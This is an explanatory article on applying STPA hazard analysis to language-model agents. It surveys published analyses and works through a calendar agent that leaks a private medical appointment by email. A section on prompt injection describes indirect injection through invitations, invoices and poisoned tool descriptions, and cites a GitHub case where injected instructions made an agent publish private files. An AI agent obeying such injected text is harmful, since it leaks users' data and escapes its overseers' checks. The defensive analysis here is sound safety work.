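# Hazard analysis of language-model agents with STPA: controller, adviser or governed process

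## What STPA asks and what a language-model agent is made of

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method of hazard analysis, the part of safety engineering concerned with identifying how a system could cause harm before it does. It is based on an accident theory by Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT. Older methods mostly involve looking for parts that break, whereas Leveson's theory treats safety as a problem of control. An accident happens when the person or system responsible for keeping a process within safe limits fails to do so, which can happen even when every part works as designed.

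Engineers developed STPA for physical systems such as aircraft, cars and power plants. A few analysts have applied it to language-model agents, programs in which a language model (the kind of AI behind ChatGPT) chooses actions and other software carries them out. They disagree about where the model belongs in the STPA diagram. Some draw it as the part that gives commands, some as an adviser to a person who gives them, and some as something people have to control. In STPA the analyst examines commands, so the model's place in the diagram determines whose commands those are.

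### Losses and hazards

The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) divides the method into four steps. Its running example is Autobrake, a controller in an airliner's brake computer that automatically applies the wheel brakes on landing or when the crew abandon a takeoff.

The first step of STPA defines the losses and hazards that the analysis should prevent. A loss is any outcome that stakeholders find unacceptable, such as death, injury, damage to the aircraft, a failed mission or a leak of sensitive information. A hazard is a state of the system that will lead to a loss under worst-case conditions in its surroundings. For Autobrake, the hazard is that the aircraft comes too close to other objects on the ground, which usually does no harm but in the worst case leads to a collision. STPA separates hazards from losses because designers control only some of what leads to a loss. The engineers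 of a nuclear plant cannot control the wind that carries radioactive material towards a town, but they can prevent the release.

A hazard has to describe the whole system without naming any of its parts. "Brake failure" names a part, so it is a possible cause of a hazard rather than a hazard. An analyst who lists it as a hazard has started guessing at causes and will easily overlook others. The list of hazards should also be short, usually no more than seven to ten entries.

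Analysts using STPA write down the hazards before they draw any controller. Two analysts who agree on the losses and the system boundary should therefore write the same hazards, even if one later draws the language model as giving commands and the other draws it as receiving them. Their lists of unsafe commands may then be completely different.

The diagram can still affect the hazard list in two ways. First, the *STPA Handbook* allows the list to be revised. If an analyst later finds an unsafe command that leads to no listed hazard, a hazard is probably missing, and the analyst goes back and adds it. Second, the analyst can choose to refine a hazard by asking what the system needs to control to prevent it. For example, "too close to other objects on the ground" is divided into insufficient deceleration on landing, deceleration too late in a takeoff, faulty steering and so on. Sub-hazards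 like these are closer to a particular design, so an analyst who already has a role for the model in mind can unintentionally write that role into them.

### The control structure

In the second step, the analyst draws the control structure. A controller is a person, organisation or program that issues commands, which STPA calls control actions. It acts on a controlled process, and the information it gets back is called feedback. Commands run down the page and feedback runs up, so height in the diagram represents authority. The flight crew sit above the brake computer and can arm Autobrake, disarm it, or bypass it and brake by hand. Autobrake sits above the wheel brakes and sends them the command Brake. STPA allows the brake computer to be both a controlled process for the crew and a controller for the brakes.

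Every controller also has a process model, which is what it takes to be true of the process it controls. *Introduction to STPA* (Thomas, 2020) calls this the controller's "beliefs", whether the controller is software or a person. Autobrake's process model includes whether the aircraft has landed and whether the crew have rejected the takeoff. Feedback keeps the model up to date, in this case from switches that register weight on the wheels and from the angle of the throttle lever. To derive these arrows, the analyst first works out what a controller is responsible for, then what it must know to do that, and then what feedback would provide that information. Sometimes that feedback turns out not to exist, in which case drawing the diagram has already exposed a flaw.

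An arrow in the control structure shows only that a controller can send a command. The remaining steps of STPA examine whether the controller will send it when needed and whether the recipient will obey.

### Unsafe control actions

The third step takes each command and asks in which circumstances it would lead to a hazard. An unsafe control action (UCA) is a command in such circumstances, and it comes in four types:

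- The controller does not give the command. Autobrake does not brake during the landing roll, although the crew have armed it.
- The controller gives the command. Autobrake brakes during a normal takeoff. Braking too weakly after landing, or harder on one side than on the other, also belongs here.
- The controller gives it too early, too late or out of order. Autobrake starts to brake too long after touchdown.
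- The controller stops too soon or carries on too long. Autobrake releases the brakes before the aircraft has slowed to taxi speed.

The last type applies only to commands that have a duration. The crew's command to switch off the brake computer is instantaneous, so the analyst marks that type as not applicable.

A complete entry names the controller, the type, the command, the context and the hazard. Mistakes tend to occur in the context, which must state the actual conditions (the aircraft is in a normal takeoff) rather than what the controller believes (the aircraft is landing). A false belief is only one possible cause, and causes belong to the fourth step. STPA assumes the worst case, so an entry stays on the list even when there is a safeguard. For example, the crew can brake by hand if Autobrake does not, but in the worst case they do not react in time.

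### Loss scenarios

The fourth step asks why. A loss scenario explains how an unsafe control action could come about, or how a sound command could fail to take effect. The handbook gives long lists of causes to search through, and some users found this part of the method ad hoc. In response Thomas (2024), in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, set out a stricter procedure with four classes of scenario, which together cover the control loop. Applied to two of Autobrake's unsafe control actions, they look like this:

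| Class of scenario | Autobrake does not brake during the landing roll | Autobrake brakes during a normal takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Wrong decision on correct feedback | Sensors show the landing, but Autobrake assumes that an earlier Brake command worked and sends no other | Sensors show a normal takeoff, and Autobrake sends Brake all the same |
| 2. Wrong feedback | The wheels skim over a wet runway and turn too slowly to register a touchdown | A signal wrongly indicates that the crew have rejected the takeoff |
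| 3. Command not carried out as given | Autobrake sends Brake, but a wiring error keeps it from the brakes | Autobrake sends nothing, but a faulty hydraulic valve applies the brakes |
| 4. Process not responding as it should | The brakes receive the command and do not grip | The brakes receive no command and seize |

An unsafe control action occurs if Autobrake decides wrongly or receives wrong feedback. The aircraft ends up in the same state if Autobrake issues the correct command but the command is lost or altered, or the brakes do not respond properly. An analysis that looks only for bad decisions by the controller misses half of the cases in the table.

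For a case to count as a wrong decision rather than wrong feedback, Thomas requires only that at least one input show the true situation, even if others contradict it. A controller that receives two conflicting signals and acts on the false one has therefore made a wrong decision, and the analyst then asks separately where the false signal came from.

Thomas's main example, the Mars Polar Lander, shows why he makes analysts look for causes that involve no failure. During the descent, the lander's legs unfolded as planned. The footpad sensors picked up the vibration and sent a momentary signal, as required, and the computer shut down the engines, as specified. No part had failed, but the craft fell to the surface at about 80 kilometres an hour.

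Thomas reports that in every application so far, the four classes have revealed critical scenarios that earlier work had missed. He lists fourteen evaluations, from nuclear power to software at Google, but he took part in several of them and gives no counts. His report is a good reason to use the classes to check for gaps, but a weaker reason to believe that they outperform other procedures by any particular margin. He also says that they involve more rules and take longer to teach.

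### The model as analyst and the model as subject

Analysts first used language models in STPA as assistants. Diemert and Weber (2023), in *Can Large Language Models assist in Hazard Analysis?*, asked ChatGPT 78 questions about a water heater and found something correct and useful in 64% of the answers. Qi, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models*, tried ChatGPT on automatic emergency brakes and electricity demand management, and judged it inadequate without human intervention.

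In work of that kind, the system under analysis is an ordinary machine, and the model helps to describe it. When the system under analysis contains a language model, the model is inside the diagram and its own outputs may be the unsafe control actions. In *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) did both kinds of work. They built a tool that drafts STPA analyses with a language model, then applied STPA to the tool. Their controllers include the model, the automatic checks on its output and the engineer on call. One danger they identified is that someone emails a report while the checks still show errors.

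*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) analyzes the deployment of advanced AI, and it also used a language model to generate the candidate loss scenarios for each unsafe control action. The paper warns that this can skew which scenarios are considered. Anyone reviewing an analysis of an agent would benefit from finding out whether a model drafted it.

### The parts of an agent

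At a developer conference, Hannah Moran of the AI company Anthropic defined agents as "models using tools in a loop" (Willison, 2025). On its own, a language model only produces output such as text. It becomes an agent when software around it treats some of that output as requests for action, performs the actions and returns the results to the model.

Anthropic illustrates the loop in its developer documentation with the example of fixing failing tests in a program. After the user asks for the fix, the model outputs a request to run the tests. The software runs them and returns three failures. The model then requests the contents of two files, and after that an edit and a second run, in which all the tests pass. The loop ends because the model's next output contains only a sentence reporting the fix, with no further request.

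Each of these requests is a tool call. Some tools come with the agent software. Others come from a separate program called a tool server, often through a shared standard called the Model Context Protocol. A tool in the Model Context Protocol (2025) has a unique name and a description of its format, and may query a database, call another service or perform a computation. The standard calls tools "model-controlled", meaning that the model can find and call them on its own, based on its context and the user's prompts.

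The context is all the information available to the model when it produces its next output. In Anthropic's software, it consists of standing instructions, tool definitions, the conversation so far, and every tool call with its result. It grows throughout a session. When it nears its maximum size, the software replaces older material with a summary, which may omit a specific instruction that the user gave at the start.

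The agent acts on the instructions of its human principals: the user who sets the task, the developer who configures the agent, and the operator who runs it as a service. They also supervise it, as far as the software allows. A developer who uses Anthropic's software can approve a tool in advance, block it, or have the program ask a person before each call. The developer can also cap the number of rounds or the money spent, and add a check that inspects every call before it runs. If a call is refused, the model receives a rejection message instead of a result, and typically tries another approach or reports that it could not proceed.

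Users can also switch the questions off, which Anthropic advises only in isolated environments. The Model Context Protocol (2026) recommends, but does not require, that a person always be able to deny a tool call. An agent's use of the protocol therefore does not show that a person approves its tool calls, and an analyst has to check how that particular agent is configured.

### Three roles

The model can occupy three places in the control structure. It is a controller when it issues commands to its tools and, through them, to files, accounts or machines. It is an adviser when it gives information or a recommendation to a person, who then issues the command. It is a governed process when developers and operators train, configure, restrict or shut it down. One model can have several of these roles at once, just as the brake computer receives commands from the crew and sends commands to the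 brakes. Which roles apply depends on the system boundary and on who has authority over what.

The choice may not make much difference. According to the *STPA Handbook*, mistakes about who controls whom usually have no significant effect on the results. For example, if an analyst draws a command as feedback, the third step will miss it because that step covers only commands, but the fourth step covers missing or late feedback and so leads to the same scenario.

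This is reassuring about a single mislabelled arrow in a completed analysis, but some analyses stop early. Qi and colleagues left out the scenarios, as had the human analysis of emergency brakes that they used for comparison. An analysis that stops at unsafe control actions has no later step to catch what the diagram obscured. Moving the model from one role to another also changes much more than one label. A developer's commands to the model appear in one diagram and may be absent from another, and the third step can only examine commands that are in the diagram.

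## Setting the boundary and choosing the model's role

Before drawing any arrows in the diagram, the analyst has to decide where the system ends and what role the model has in it. The boundary comes first because it limits the choice of role. If the developer is outside the boundary, for example, the diagram cannot show the model as a process that the developer governs.

### Where the system ends

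Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, adapted STPA to machine learning in general and called the result PHASE (Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems). They set the system boundary according to what the designers can at least partly control, what the analyst can find out, and what regulations or company policies require the analysis to cover. They compare this to a roof repair, where the builders can put up a fence on the roof they are repairing but not on the neighbour's, so the neighbour's roof is outside the system.

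Published analyses of language models use boundaries of very different sizes. At the small end, Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, analyse a single application, an agent that resolves clashes in a user's calendar. Its three tools list events, change an event and send an email. They chose a narrow agent because it is hard to state precise safety requirements for one with a wide range of tasks. With only three tools, they could write rules that software can enforce, such as requiring every change to an event to be followed directly by one email to each attendee. The drawback of such a small boundary is that the analysis takes as given the decisions of the people who build and configure the agent.

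A wider boundary includes both the tool and the person using it. *Hazard Analysis for RAG-LLM Systems* (Charnetzki and Pomales, 2025) uses the example of a fictional intelligence team that queries a model, which answers from documents that other software has looked up. The paper traces a chain from the user's query through the model's output to the user's decision, and harm occurs only after the decision. This boundary can expose hazards that a test of the model alone would miss. Rismani and colleagues give the example of a hospital model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The model could pass an accuracy audit and still contribute to a death if a doctor trusts it too much or misreads the warning.

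The boundary can also enclose a whole company. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, treats an AI company as the system and the internet as outside it. The model is an agent that runs research experiments for the company's staff and might try to leak the company's code. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues also draw the boundary around an AI company in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*. The diagram then includes the staff who can shut the agent down, so the analyst can examine their decisions too. However, such a diagram requires a lot of information. Carlucci and colleagues had to piece together a generic company from public documents, which an analyst employed by the company could improve on. They also left out most of the detail of code review and access control to keep the diagram readable.

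### Whose losses count

The boundary largely determines whose losses the analyst considers. In an example from Doshi and colleagues, a user books treatment for a sexually transmitted disease at the time of a work meeting, and the agent moves the meeting and reveals the reason in an email to coworkers. The loss is the user's privacy. In Mylius's analysis, the agent leaks confidential code, and all six losses he lists are the company's: intellectual property, research productivity, reputation, money, legal compliance and the ability to operate. He notes that a full analysis might add other stakeholders' losses, such as damage to national security.

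Carlucci and colleagues treat society as a separate stakeholder, one level above the company. If someone steals the company's technology, the company loses intellectual property and society may face the technology's uncontrolled spread. They analyze only the company's side because they think mixing the two levels would make the results too diffuse to act on. This is a reasonable way to keep the analysis manageable, but it excludes loss of life, which they assign to the higher level. A reader mainly concerned about the public would need a second analysis with a wider boundary.

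In *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025) deliberately went beyond the usual boundary. Their example is an assistant that recommends hiking trails, and their 20 stakeholders include local businesses and the organisations that manage the trails. With a language model's help, they listed 145 losses and 1,159 hazards, then merged the hazards into 50. One was that the system recommends trails in ecologically sensitive areas, which they say they would not have anticipated otherwise. But the *STPA Handbook* usually recommends at most 10 hazards, and some of the 50, such as the lack of a central dashboard, are missing features rather than dangerous states.

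One way to check a boundary is to ask whether anyone or anything inside it could prevent each hazard. Rismani and colleagues analysed how artists use an image generator to make storyboards for videos. The boundary "use of the demo" was too vague to tell whether anyone could control a given hazard, so they narrowed it to making and publishing one storyboard. Within that boundary, the artist can change the prompt or decide not to publish, and safety filters can block an image.

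Mylius also limits the boundary to the period when the agent is in use, and assumes that the company's teams have already developed and tested the safeguards. His analysis therefore cannot reveal an unsafe decision that those teams made during testing.

### Three tests for the role

Once the boundary is in place, three questions help to find the model's role.

The model is a controller if its output can change something without a person deciding. The calendar agent, for example, can move a meeting by calling a tool before anyone has read about the change. A person may still be in charge at a higher level. *Operationalizing Wargaming for STPA-SEC of AI-Enabled Systems* (Walsh, Schulker and Cunningham, 2026) applies STPA-SEC, the version of STPA that covers deliberate attacks, to drones that guard the perimeter of a base. One operator tells an agent what the drones should achieve, and the agent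 directs them through a tool server. The agent is a controller because the operator does not choose each command.

*Does a person choose on the strength of the output?* If so, the model is an adviser, and its output is feedback to that person. This holds only if the person is free to do otherwise. Rismani and colleagues drew the sepsis warning in two ways to show the difference:

- If doctors may ignore the alarm, it is feedback. The diagram has two commands, both from the doctor: order a blood test, and diagnose and prescribe.
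- If the hospital requires doctors to use the warning system, the system moves above the doctor in the diagram and its alarm becomes a third command.

With the second diagram, the analyst considers alarms that are missing, false, late or too frequent in the third step of STPA rather than the fourth. The software is identical in both diagrams, so the analyst can't choose between them by inspecting it and has to find out what the hospital's rules are.

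*Who can reconfigure, restrict or stop the model?* Anyone who can is a controller, and the model is a process they govern. For the trail assistant, Hong and colleagues examine the data scientists who switch to another version of the model or rewrite its prompts. One unsafe control action is upgrading the model without enough analysis. Almost every deployed model has such controllers, so the question is mainly useful for listing them. If some are outside the boundary, the analyst can widen it or record what the analysis assumes about them.

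A model can pass all three tests. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) point out in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* that AI may be both a controller and a controlled process within one system. The drone agent takes instructions from the operator, directs the drones and sends alerts to the operator. A role describes the relationship between the model and one other part of the system, so the analyst draws the model once and labels each arrow separately.

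Choosing which arrows in the control structure to examine in detail is harder. The trail assistant advises hikers, who use its recommendations to decide where to walk. However, Hong and colleagues work through a command that the data scientists issue. Their example therefore covers careless upgrades but not hikers who follow bad advice.

### When approval is optional

An approval step puts a person between the model's request and its effect. For the calls that need approval, the model is an adviser and the person's approval is the command. Many agents ask for approval only for some calls, so the model's role changes from one call to the next.

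Doshi and colleagues propose that software outside the agent check every tool call against four kinds of rule. The software blocks some calls, requires others, allows others automatically, and refers the rest to the user. For example, it could ask the user before the agent emails anyone outside the company but not before it emails a colleague. The model would then be an adviser on external email and a controller of internal email, even though it uses the same tool for both.

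The analyst should therefore assign a role to each kind of call, and state the approval setting in the context of each unsafe control action. For the calendar agent, two entries might read:

- The agent sends an email that contains private details to a colleague while internal email needs no approval.
- The user approves an email that contains private details to someone outside the company.

Both lead to the same hazard, but they have different controllers and will have different causes.

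The approval setting also needs its own arrow in the control structure, because switching off requests for approval, as Anthropic's software allows, is a command that can be unsafe. For instance, the user might do it while the agent has access to a live customer database. If someone can change the setting while the agent is running, it is safest to draw the agent as a controller even if approval is normally on. Approval is then treated as a safeguard, and the agent's unsafe control actions stay on the list.

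The STPA drafting tool of Tetteh and colleagues offers a similar choice of modes. In one mode, an engineer can review and revise the model's work after every step, which makes the model an adviser. In the other, the tool runs unattended, and if a report passes the automatic checks, the tool can email it without anyone deciding to send it. Tetteh and colleagues list the model as a controller, which fits the unattended mode better.

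Charnetzki and Pomales suggest asking whether the workflow *requires* explicit human review and approval. An approval button that users are free to bypass does not make approval a requirement. People may also approve requests without reading them, which makes their approval a weaker safeguard but does not change who gives the command.

### PHASE as an earlier guideline

PHASE appeared in October 2024, before any of the analyses in the table below, and none of its three case studies is a language model. They place the model as follows:

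- **Sepsis warning.** A linear regression, a simple statistical model, estimates the risk of sepsis in premature babies at a Dutch hospital. It is an adviser if doctors may ignore it and a controller if they must use it.
- **Insulin delivery.** A program that learns by trial and error sets the amount and timing of insulin for an artificial pancreas. It is a controller, and the patient takes no active part.
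- **Storyboards.** A text-to-image model turns an artist's prompts into pictures. The main paper describes it as a controlled process, but the supplement calls it an "automated controller".

The image generator is the closest to a language model because it works from written prompts, but it outputs a picture and calls no tools. Rismani and colleagues say that none of their cases involves agentic AI. They do not explain the two labels for the image generator. Both labels could be right, since the product team sets limits on the model and the model determines the image, but a reader cannot tell which arrow each label refers to.

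The storyboard case also shows that the choice of boundary affects which unsafe control actions an analysis finds. Rismani and colleagues analyzed the case three times. They found 22 unsafe control actions in the preparation of training data, by two teams of staff and an automatic filter. The image generator is not in that diagram. They found 16 in the public demo, where the generator works alongside filters for prompts and images. They found nine when a filmmaker uses the demo to make a video for a client, including vague instructions from the client.

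PHASE keeps the four steps of STPA but adapts each one. It adds losses such as loss of privacy or creativity to the traditional ones of injury and damage. It draws boundaries around the development and use of a model rather than around the model itself, because developers control the data and the design but not exactly what the model learns. It allows roles to depend on context. It sorts unsafe control actions into malfunctions, poor design or misuse, and failures of coordination. It also adds loss scenarios in which retraining or new uses change a model's capabilities faster than the safeguards change.

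Rismani and colleagues consider those last scenarios unique to AI. An analyst using ordinary STPA could also find them by asking whether a controller's process model is out of date, so the addition is more a useful reminder than a new kind of cause. The case studies are also a weak test of PHASE, because the lead author carried them out by following the standard STPA steps, with advice from experts, and then developed PHASE from that experience. They are good evidence that STPA can be applied to machine learning, but they do not show that PHASE finds more than unmodified STPA.

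It is best to avoid the case studies' habit of naming parts of the system in hazards. For example, one hazard they give for the sepsis warning is that the physician misunderstands the model's output. By the standard of the *STPA Handbook*, such statements describe causes rather than hazards. This one also assumes that the model is an adviser before the analyst has drawn the diagram.

### The published analyses

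The table covers eight analyses from February 2025 to July 2026. Neither Charnetzki and Pomales nor Doshi and colleagues draw a control structure, so for their analyses the table gives the model's role implied by the tests above.

| Authors and date | System | Boundary | Role of the model | Other controllers | What the authors counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues, February 2025 | Assistant that recommends trails | The application and the people it affects, directly or indirectly | Governed process in the worked example | Data scientists, operators | 20 stakeholders, 145 losses, 1,159 hazards merged into 50 |
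| Mylius, June 2025 | Research agent inside an AI company | The company | Controller and governed process | Safety team, agent software, monitoring models, human auditor | 6 losses, 18 hazards |
| Charnetzki and Pomales, September 2025 | Model that answers questions for intelligence staff | The user and the tool | Adviser | The user | 6 critical hazard scenarios |
| Barrett and colleagues, December 2025 | Agents that monitor chats for an intelligence agency | One control loop, in operation | Controller or governed process | People who train and monitor the AI | Causes of lost control, by part of the loop |
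| Doshi and colleagues, January 2026 | Calendar agent | One application | Controller, or adviser where the user must confirm | The user, software that checks tool calls | 2 safety requirements |
| Walsh and colleagues, March 2026 | Drones that guard a base | The operator, the agent and the drones | Controller below a person | The operator, flight control software | 4 losses, 21 potential attacks |
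| Carlucci and colleagues, *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, June 2026 | Coding agent inside an AI company | The company | Controller and governed process | Safety and security staff, software engineers | 6 losses, 8 hazards |
| Tetteh and colleagues, July 2026 | Tool that drafts STPA analyses | The tool and its engineer | Controller | Automatic checks, comparison between models, export gate, engineer on call | 96 to 144 unsafe control actions |

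Mylius, Walsh and colleagues, and Carlucci and colleagues each draw a full control structure and continue the analysis through to scenarios or attacks. Barrett and colleagues also model a control structure for their chat-monitoring example. Hong and colleagues draw one too, but they first had to design new controllers because the original application had so few. Tetteh and colleagues' tool generates a control structure, then goes straight from unsafe control actions to safety constraints, skipping the loss scenarios of STPA's fourth step.

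The other two analyses only borrow from STPA. Charnetzki and Pomales present a chain of events with six typical hazard scenarios along it. Doshi and colleagues work from stakeholders to losses, then to the behaviour that could cause those losses, and then to requirements, without listing unsafe control actions. Both approaches can be useful, but neither checks each command in turn. Someone who commissions an analysis and needs the complete method can ask for compliance with J3307, a standard the engineering body SAE released in March 2025. According to *Quality Control for Real-World STPA* (2026), the standard defines what an analysis needs to count as a compliant STPA, and contracts can refer to it.

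The table is not exhaustive. For example, *Ensuring Safety in AI/LLM Systems for Open-Source Intelligence* (Davison, Walsh and Lau) also takes an STPA-guided approach to language models, here used to gather intelligence from public sources.

The numbers in the last column are a poor basis for comparing how dangerous the systems are. Tetteh and colleagues got 144 unsafe control actions for their tool when they gave the models no special principles to follow and 96 when they gave them the full set, although the system under analysis was the same both times. Human judgement also affects the results. Carlucci and colleagues expect other analysts with the same sources to draw a different control structure and find different hazards.

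## Drawing the model as the controller of its tools

Doshi and colleagues do not draw a control structure for their calendar agent, although the agent is plainly a controller. Drawing one is easy because an agent's software already contains nearly every part of an STPA control structure. The process model and the feedback are the two parts that fit poorly.

### One pass around the loop

Thomas (2024), in *STPA Introduction*, divides the control loop into more parts than a controller, a process and two arrows. An actuator carries out the controller's commands, and a sensor produces the feedback. The controller has a process model, which represents its current beliefs, and a control algorithm, which uses those beliefs to select a command.

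Suppose that a user adds an appointment that clashes with a meeting. The loop then runs as follows:

1. The agent software assembles the context, including the new appointment. The context holds the process model.
2. The language model produces a request to call the tool `list_events`. This request is the control action. The control algorithm is the prompt together with the model's weights, the numbers that training has set.
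3. The tool server runs the request against the calendar. The server is the actuator and the calendar is the controlled process.
4. The server returns the list of events, which is the feedback. The server is therefore the sensor as well.
5. The software adds the list to the context and runs the model again. The model can now request `update_event` to move the meeting and `send_email` to tell people about it.

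*Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent System* (2026) explains that the software that executes the call also holds the functions and the credentials. This software can refuse to execute the call. In the analyst's drawing, it is part of the actuator if it forwards every call, but a separate controller if it can refuse calls, because a refusal can also be unsafe. Walsh and colleagues likewise draw a tool server below their drone agent.

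Calls that only read information also need entries, because an agent gets most of its feedback by requesting it, whereas a brake computer's sensors report continuously. If the agent moves a meeting without first calling `list_events`, the feedback is missing because the agent did not request it.

### A process model that nobody can read

An analyst can print out a model's whole context, but not a pilot's beliefs. The context shows what information the model received, but not how the model interpreted it. Barrett and colleagues define an AI controller's process model as its understanding of the process from training, which would put it in the weights. Both the context and the weights matter for the calendar agent. The context includes the meeting at noon, while any general assumption about which appointments people keep private from their colleagues is in the weights, where no one can look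 it up.

The weights are also part of the control algorithm, so it is hard to tell a false belief from a bad decision. An engineer can find out which occurred in Autobrake by reading the specification, but with a language model the engineer sees only the context and the output.

Not knowing why the model acted matters less for finding loss scenarios than for making repairs. The four classes of scenario depend on what the feedback showed, which a log of the context records. But an engineer who cannot tell why the model revealed something has no particular belief to correct, which is one reason to put the safeguard outside the model.

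### Prompt injection as corrupted feedback

A faulty switch can make the brake computer register a landing that has not happened, but it cannot give the computer a new task, because the computer treats the signal as a measurement whatever its value. Text that a language model receives as feedback, however, can act as a command. This is possible because, as *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) describes, the software turns the entire conversation, including tool results, into a single string for the model.

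In a prompt injection, an attacker places instructions in the model's input so that the model departs from its task. Girrens and Wang (2026), in *SPA*, trace the problem to instructions and data sharing one natural-language channel. The instructions may be in the prompt itself (direct injection) or in an email, web page or file that the agent reads later (indirect injection).

On the diagram, an indirect injection travels up a feedback arrow but has the effect of a command from above. Whoever wrote it influences the agent without appearing in the control structure. Thomas reproduces Young's 2014 adaptation of the STPA causal diagram, which covers deliberate attacks. It includes malformed feedback and unauthorised communication from a malicious controller, and an indirect injection is both at once.

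The analyst can look for such routes by asking who can write text that travels along each feedback arrow. For the calendar agent, this could include anyone who can send the user an invitation, because `list_events` returns the details of every event. Doshi and colleagues cite a real case on the code-hosting site GitHub, where injected instructions led an agent to read files in a private repository and publish their contents.

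An attacker does not always need to give the agent instructions. In an example from Girrens and Wang, an invoice contains the attacker's bank account number, and the agent pays the invoice as the user wanted, but to the wrong account. This is ordinary false feedback, which STPA has always covered. The example also shows why stored memory needs a feedback arrow. The agent reads and saves the invoice on Monday, and the harm occurs on Tuesday, when the user asks it to pay the invoice from the day before.

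Tool descriptions also reach the model, and they are easy to leave off the diagram because they arrive before any tool has run. *Aligning Tool Descriptions and Implementations to Detect Prompt Injections in LLM Agents* (Song, Dai and Tao, 2026) studies attackers who hide instructions in these descriptions. The instructions can take effect even if the agent never calls the tool. The paper's detection method uses a language model to summarise what each tool's code does and compare the summary with the description. In a test on 503 tools, 377 of them with poisoned descriptions, the method gave the right answer for 93.8%. However, it requires access to the code and assumes that the code is harmless. The supplier of each tool therefore belongs on the diagram, with an arrow into the agent's context.

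### The email about a medical appointment

The main example in Doshi and colleagues involves no attacker. A user has an event called "STD treatment appointment" that clashes with a noon work meeting with a colleague, Bob. The agent asks whether to move the meeting to three o'clock, and the user agrees. The email about the change then discloses the appointment.

Every tool worked as designed. The agent is supposed to read the calendar, move meetings and send emails, and the user had agreed to the move. The harm came when the agent put information from `list_events` or the user into `send_email`. Doshi and colleagues compare this to older software failures in which two features are safe separately but unsafe together.

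They reach their safety rules in five steps:

1. List the people the agent affects. The user is a direct stakeholder, and the other people at the meeting are indirect ones.
2. Ask what each of them values. The user values privacy, and the others value hearing about changes in good time.
3. Turn each value into a loss, such as a leak of private information or a late notice.
4. Identify behaviour that could cause the loss, such as private details in an email.
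5. Decide which losses are important enough to prevent, and write requirements for them.

This leads to two requirements. Notification emails must contain only the event's time, location, title and description, and no private information unless the user explicitly authorises it. Whenever the agent changes an event, it must promptly notify all the other attendees.

Software cannot check whether a detail is "essential" or a notice "prompt", so Doshi and colleagues restate both requirements in terms of data and tool calls. The first becomes an information-flow rule, which limits where data may go. The details of an event must be kept private from anyone who is not attending it. Anything derived from those details is at least as private, and no email may contain data that must be kept private from its recipient. Bob is not attending the medical appointment, so neither its title nor a paraphrase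 of it may appear in an email to him. The second becomes a sequence rule, which requires the agent to call `send_email` once for every attendee directly after each `update_event`.

The restatement is more precise but loses some of the original meaning. An email containing irrelevant but non-private details would satisfy the information-flow rule, although it violates the first requirement. An analyst who formalises a requirement should keep the original wording beside the rule so that a reviewer can see such gaps.

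### Four tiers and the labels they need

Doshi and colleagues sort the rules that outside software would enforce into four tiers:

| Tier | What the software does | Example for the calendar agent |
|---|---|---|
| Blocklist | Refuses the flow | Private data may not go into `send_email` |
| Mustlist | Requires the flow | After each `update_event`, the agent must call `send_email` once per attendee |
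| Allowlist | Permits the flow without asking | The first email to each attendee after a change needs no confirmation |
| Confirmation | Asks the user | The user decides whether an email may include private information |

Private data appears in two tiers because the first requirement makes an exception for information that the user authorises.

Developers can set the tiers more or less strictly. A cautious policy might block every `send_email` that follows a `list_events`, since the model may have seen private details. But an agent that must read the calendar to find a clash could never send the notices that the mustlist requires. Doshi and colleagues suggest less strict options, such as hiding unrelated events from the model before it writes the email or allowing emails that follow an approved template.

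To apply the rules, the software needs information on which data is private and which tools send data out. The Model Context Protocol offers only a few optional annotations of this sort, and advises users of the protocol not to trust them. Doshi and colleagues propose that every tool server provide at least three labels: what the tool can do (read, write or execute, for example), how confidential the data is, and whether the output is verified or untrusted. A label may also mark an item as possibly personal information, in which case the software can ask the user.

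In STPA terms, the labels are feedback to the checking software, and wrong feedback leads to wrong decisions. *From Tool Connection to Execution Control* (2026) tested several ways of controlling tool calls, and all of them released a secret when the label on its source was missing or wrong. *APPA* (2026) handles missing labels conservatively, so they never let through a call that a full set of labels would have stopped, but this does not help with false labels. Doshi and colleagues expect companies to be able to trust the labels on their own tools, but think an open market would need measures such as certification or a list of approved vendors.

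### What the Alloy check covers

To test the idea, Doshi and colleagues described the extended protocol in Alloy, a language for modelling systems in formal logic. They modelled the steps of a run, the tools, and the messages with their labels, and defined a privacy leak as private data reaching a tool not authorised to receive it. Alloy's analyser searches for a leak in every possible run up to a fixed size.

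Without the rules, the analyser quickly found runs in which private data ended up in an external email. It found none once the rules and the user's confirmation were in place. It still found safe runs in which the agent creates an event, reschedules it and emails the participants, so the rules had not blocked everything.

The search was exhaustive only within its bounds, so it does not rule out a leak in a longer run or with other tools. It also assumes that the labels are correct and that every call passes through the check. The search did not involve a language model, and the software to intercept real calls was planned but not yet built. The Alloy result is good evidence that the rules are consistent and can prevent this leak, but it does not show how well an agent would work under them.

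### The unsafe control actions this role produces

Doshi and colleagues only adapt STPA and print no table of unsafe control actions. An analyst who continued from their example could write entries like these:

| Kind of error | Example entry | STPA type |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong tool | The agent calls `update_event` when the new appointment clashes with nothing | Given |
| Wrong arguments | The agent calls `update_event` with a time at which an attendee is busy | Given |
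| Wrong order | The agent calls `update_event` before `list_events` has returned the current calendar | Too early or out of order |
| Missing follow-up | The agent does not call `send_email` after moving a meeting that other people attend | Not given |
| Data carried between tools | The agent calls `send_email` with details of an event that the recipient does not attend | Given |

STPA's remaining type of unsafe control action, stopping too soon or continuing too long, rarely applies because most tool calls are instantaneous. It would apply to a call that starts a continuing process, such as a recording.

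The last row of the table is the easiest to miss. Someone who considers `send_email` by itself will think of wrong recipients and missing emails. To find the leak, the analyst also has to ask which earlier results the email's text might contain, and include the source of that data in the entry's context.

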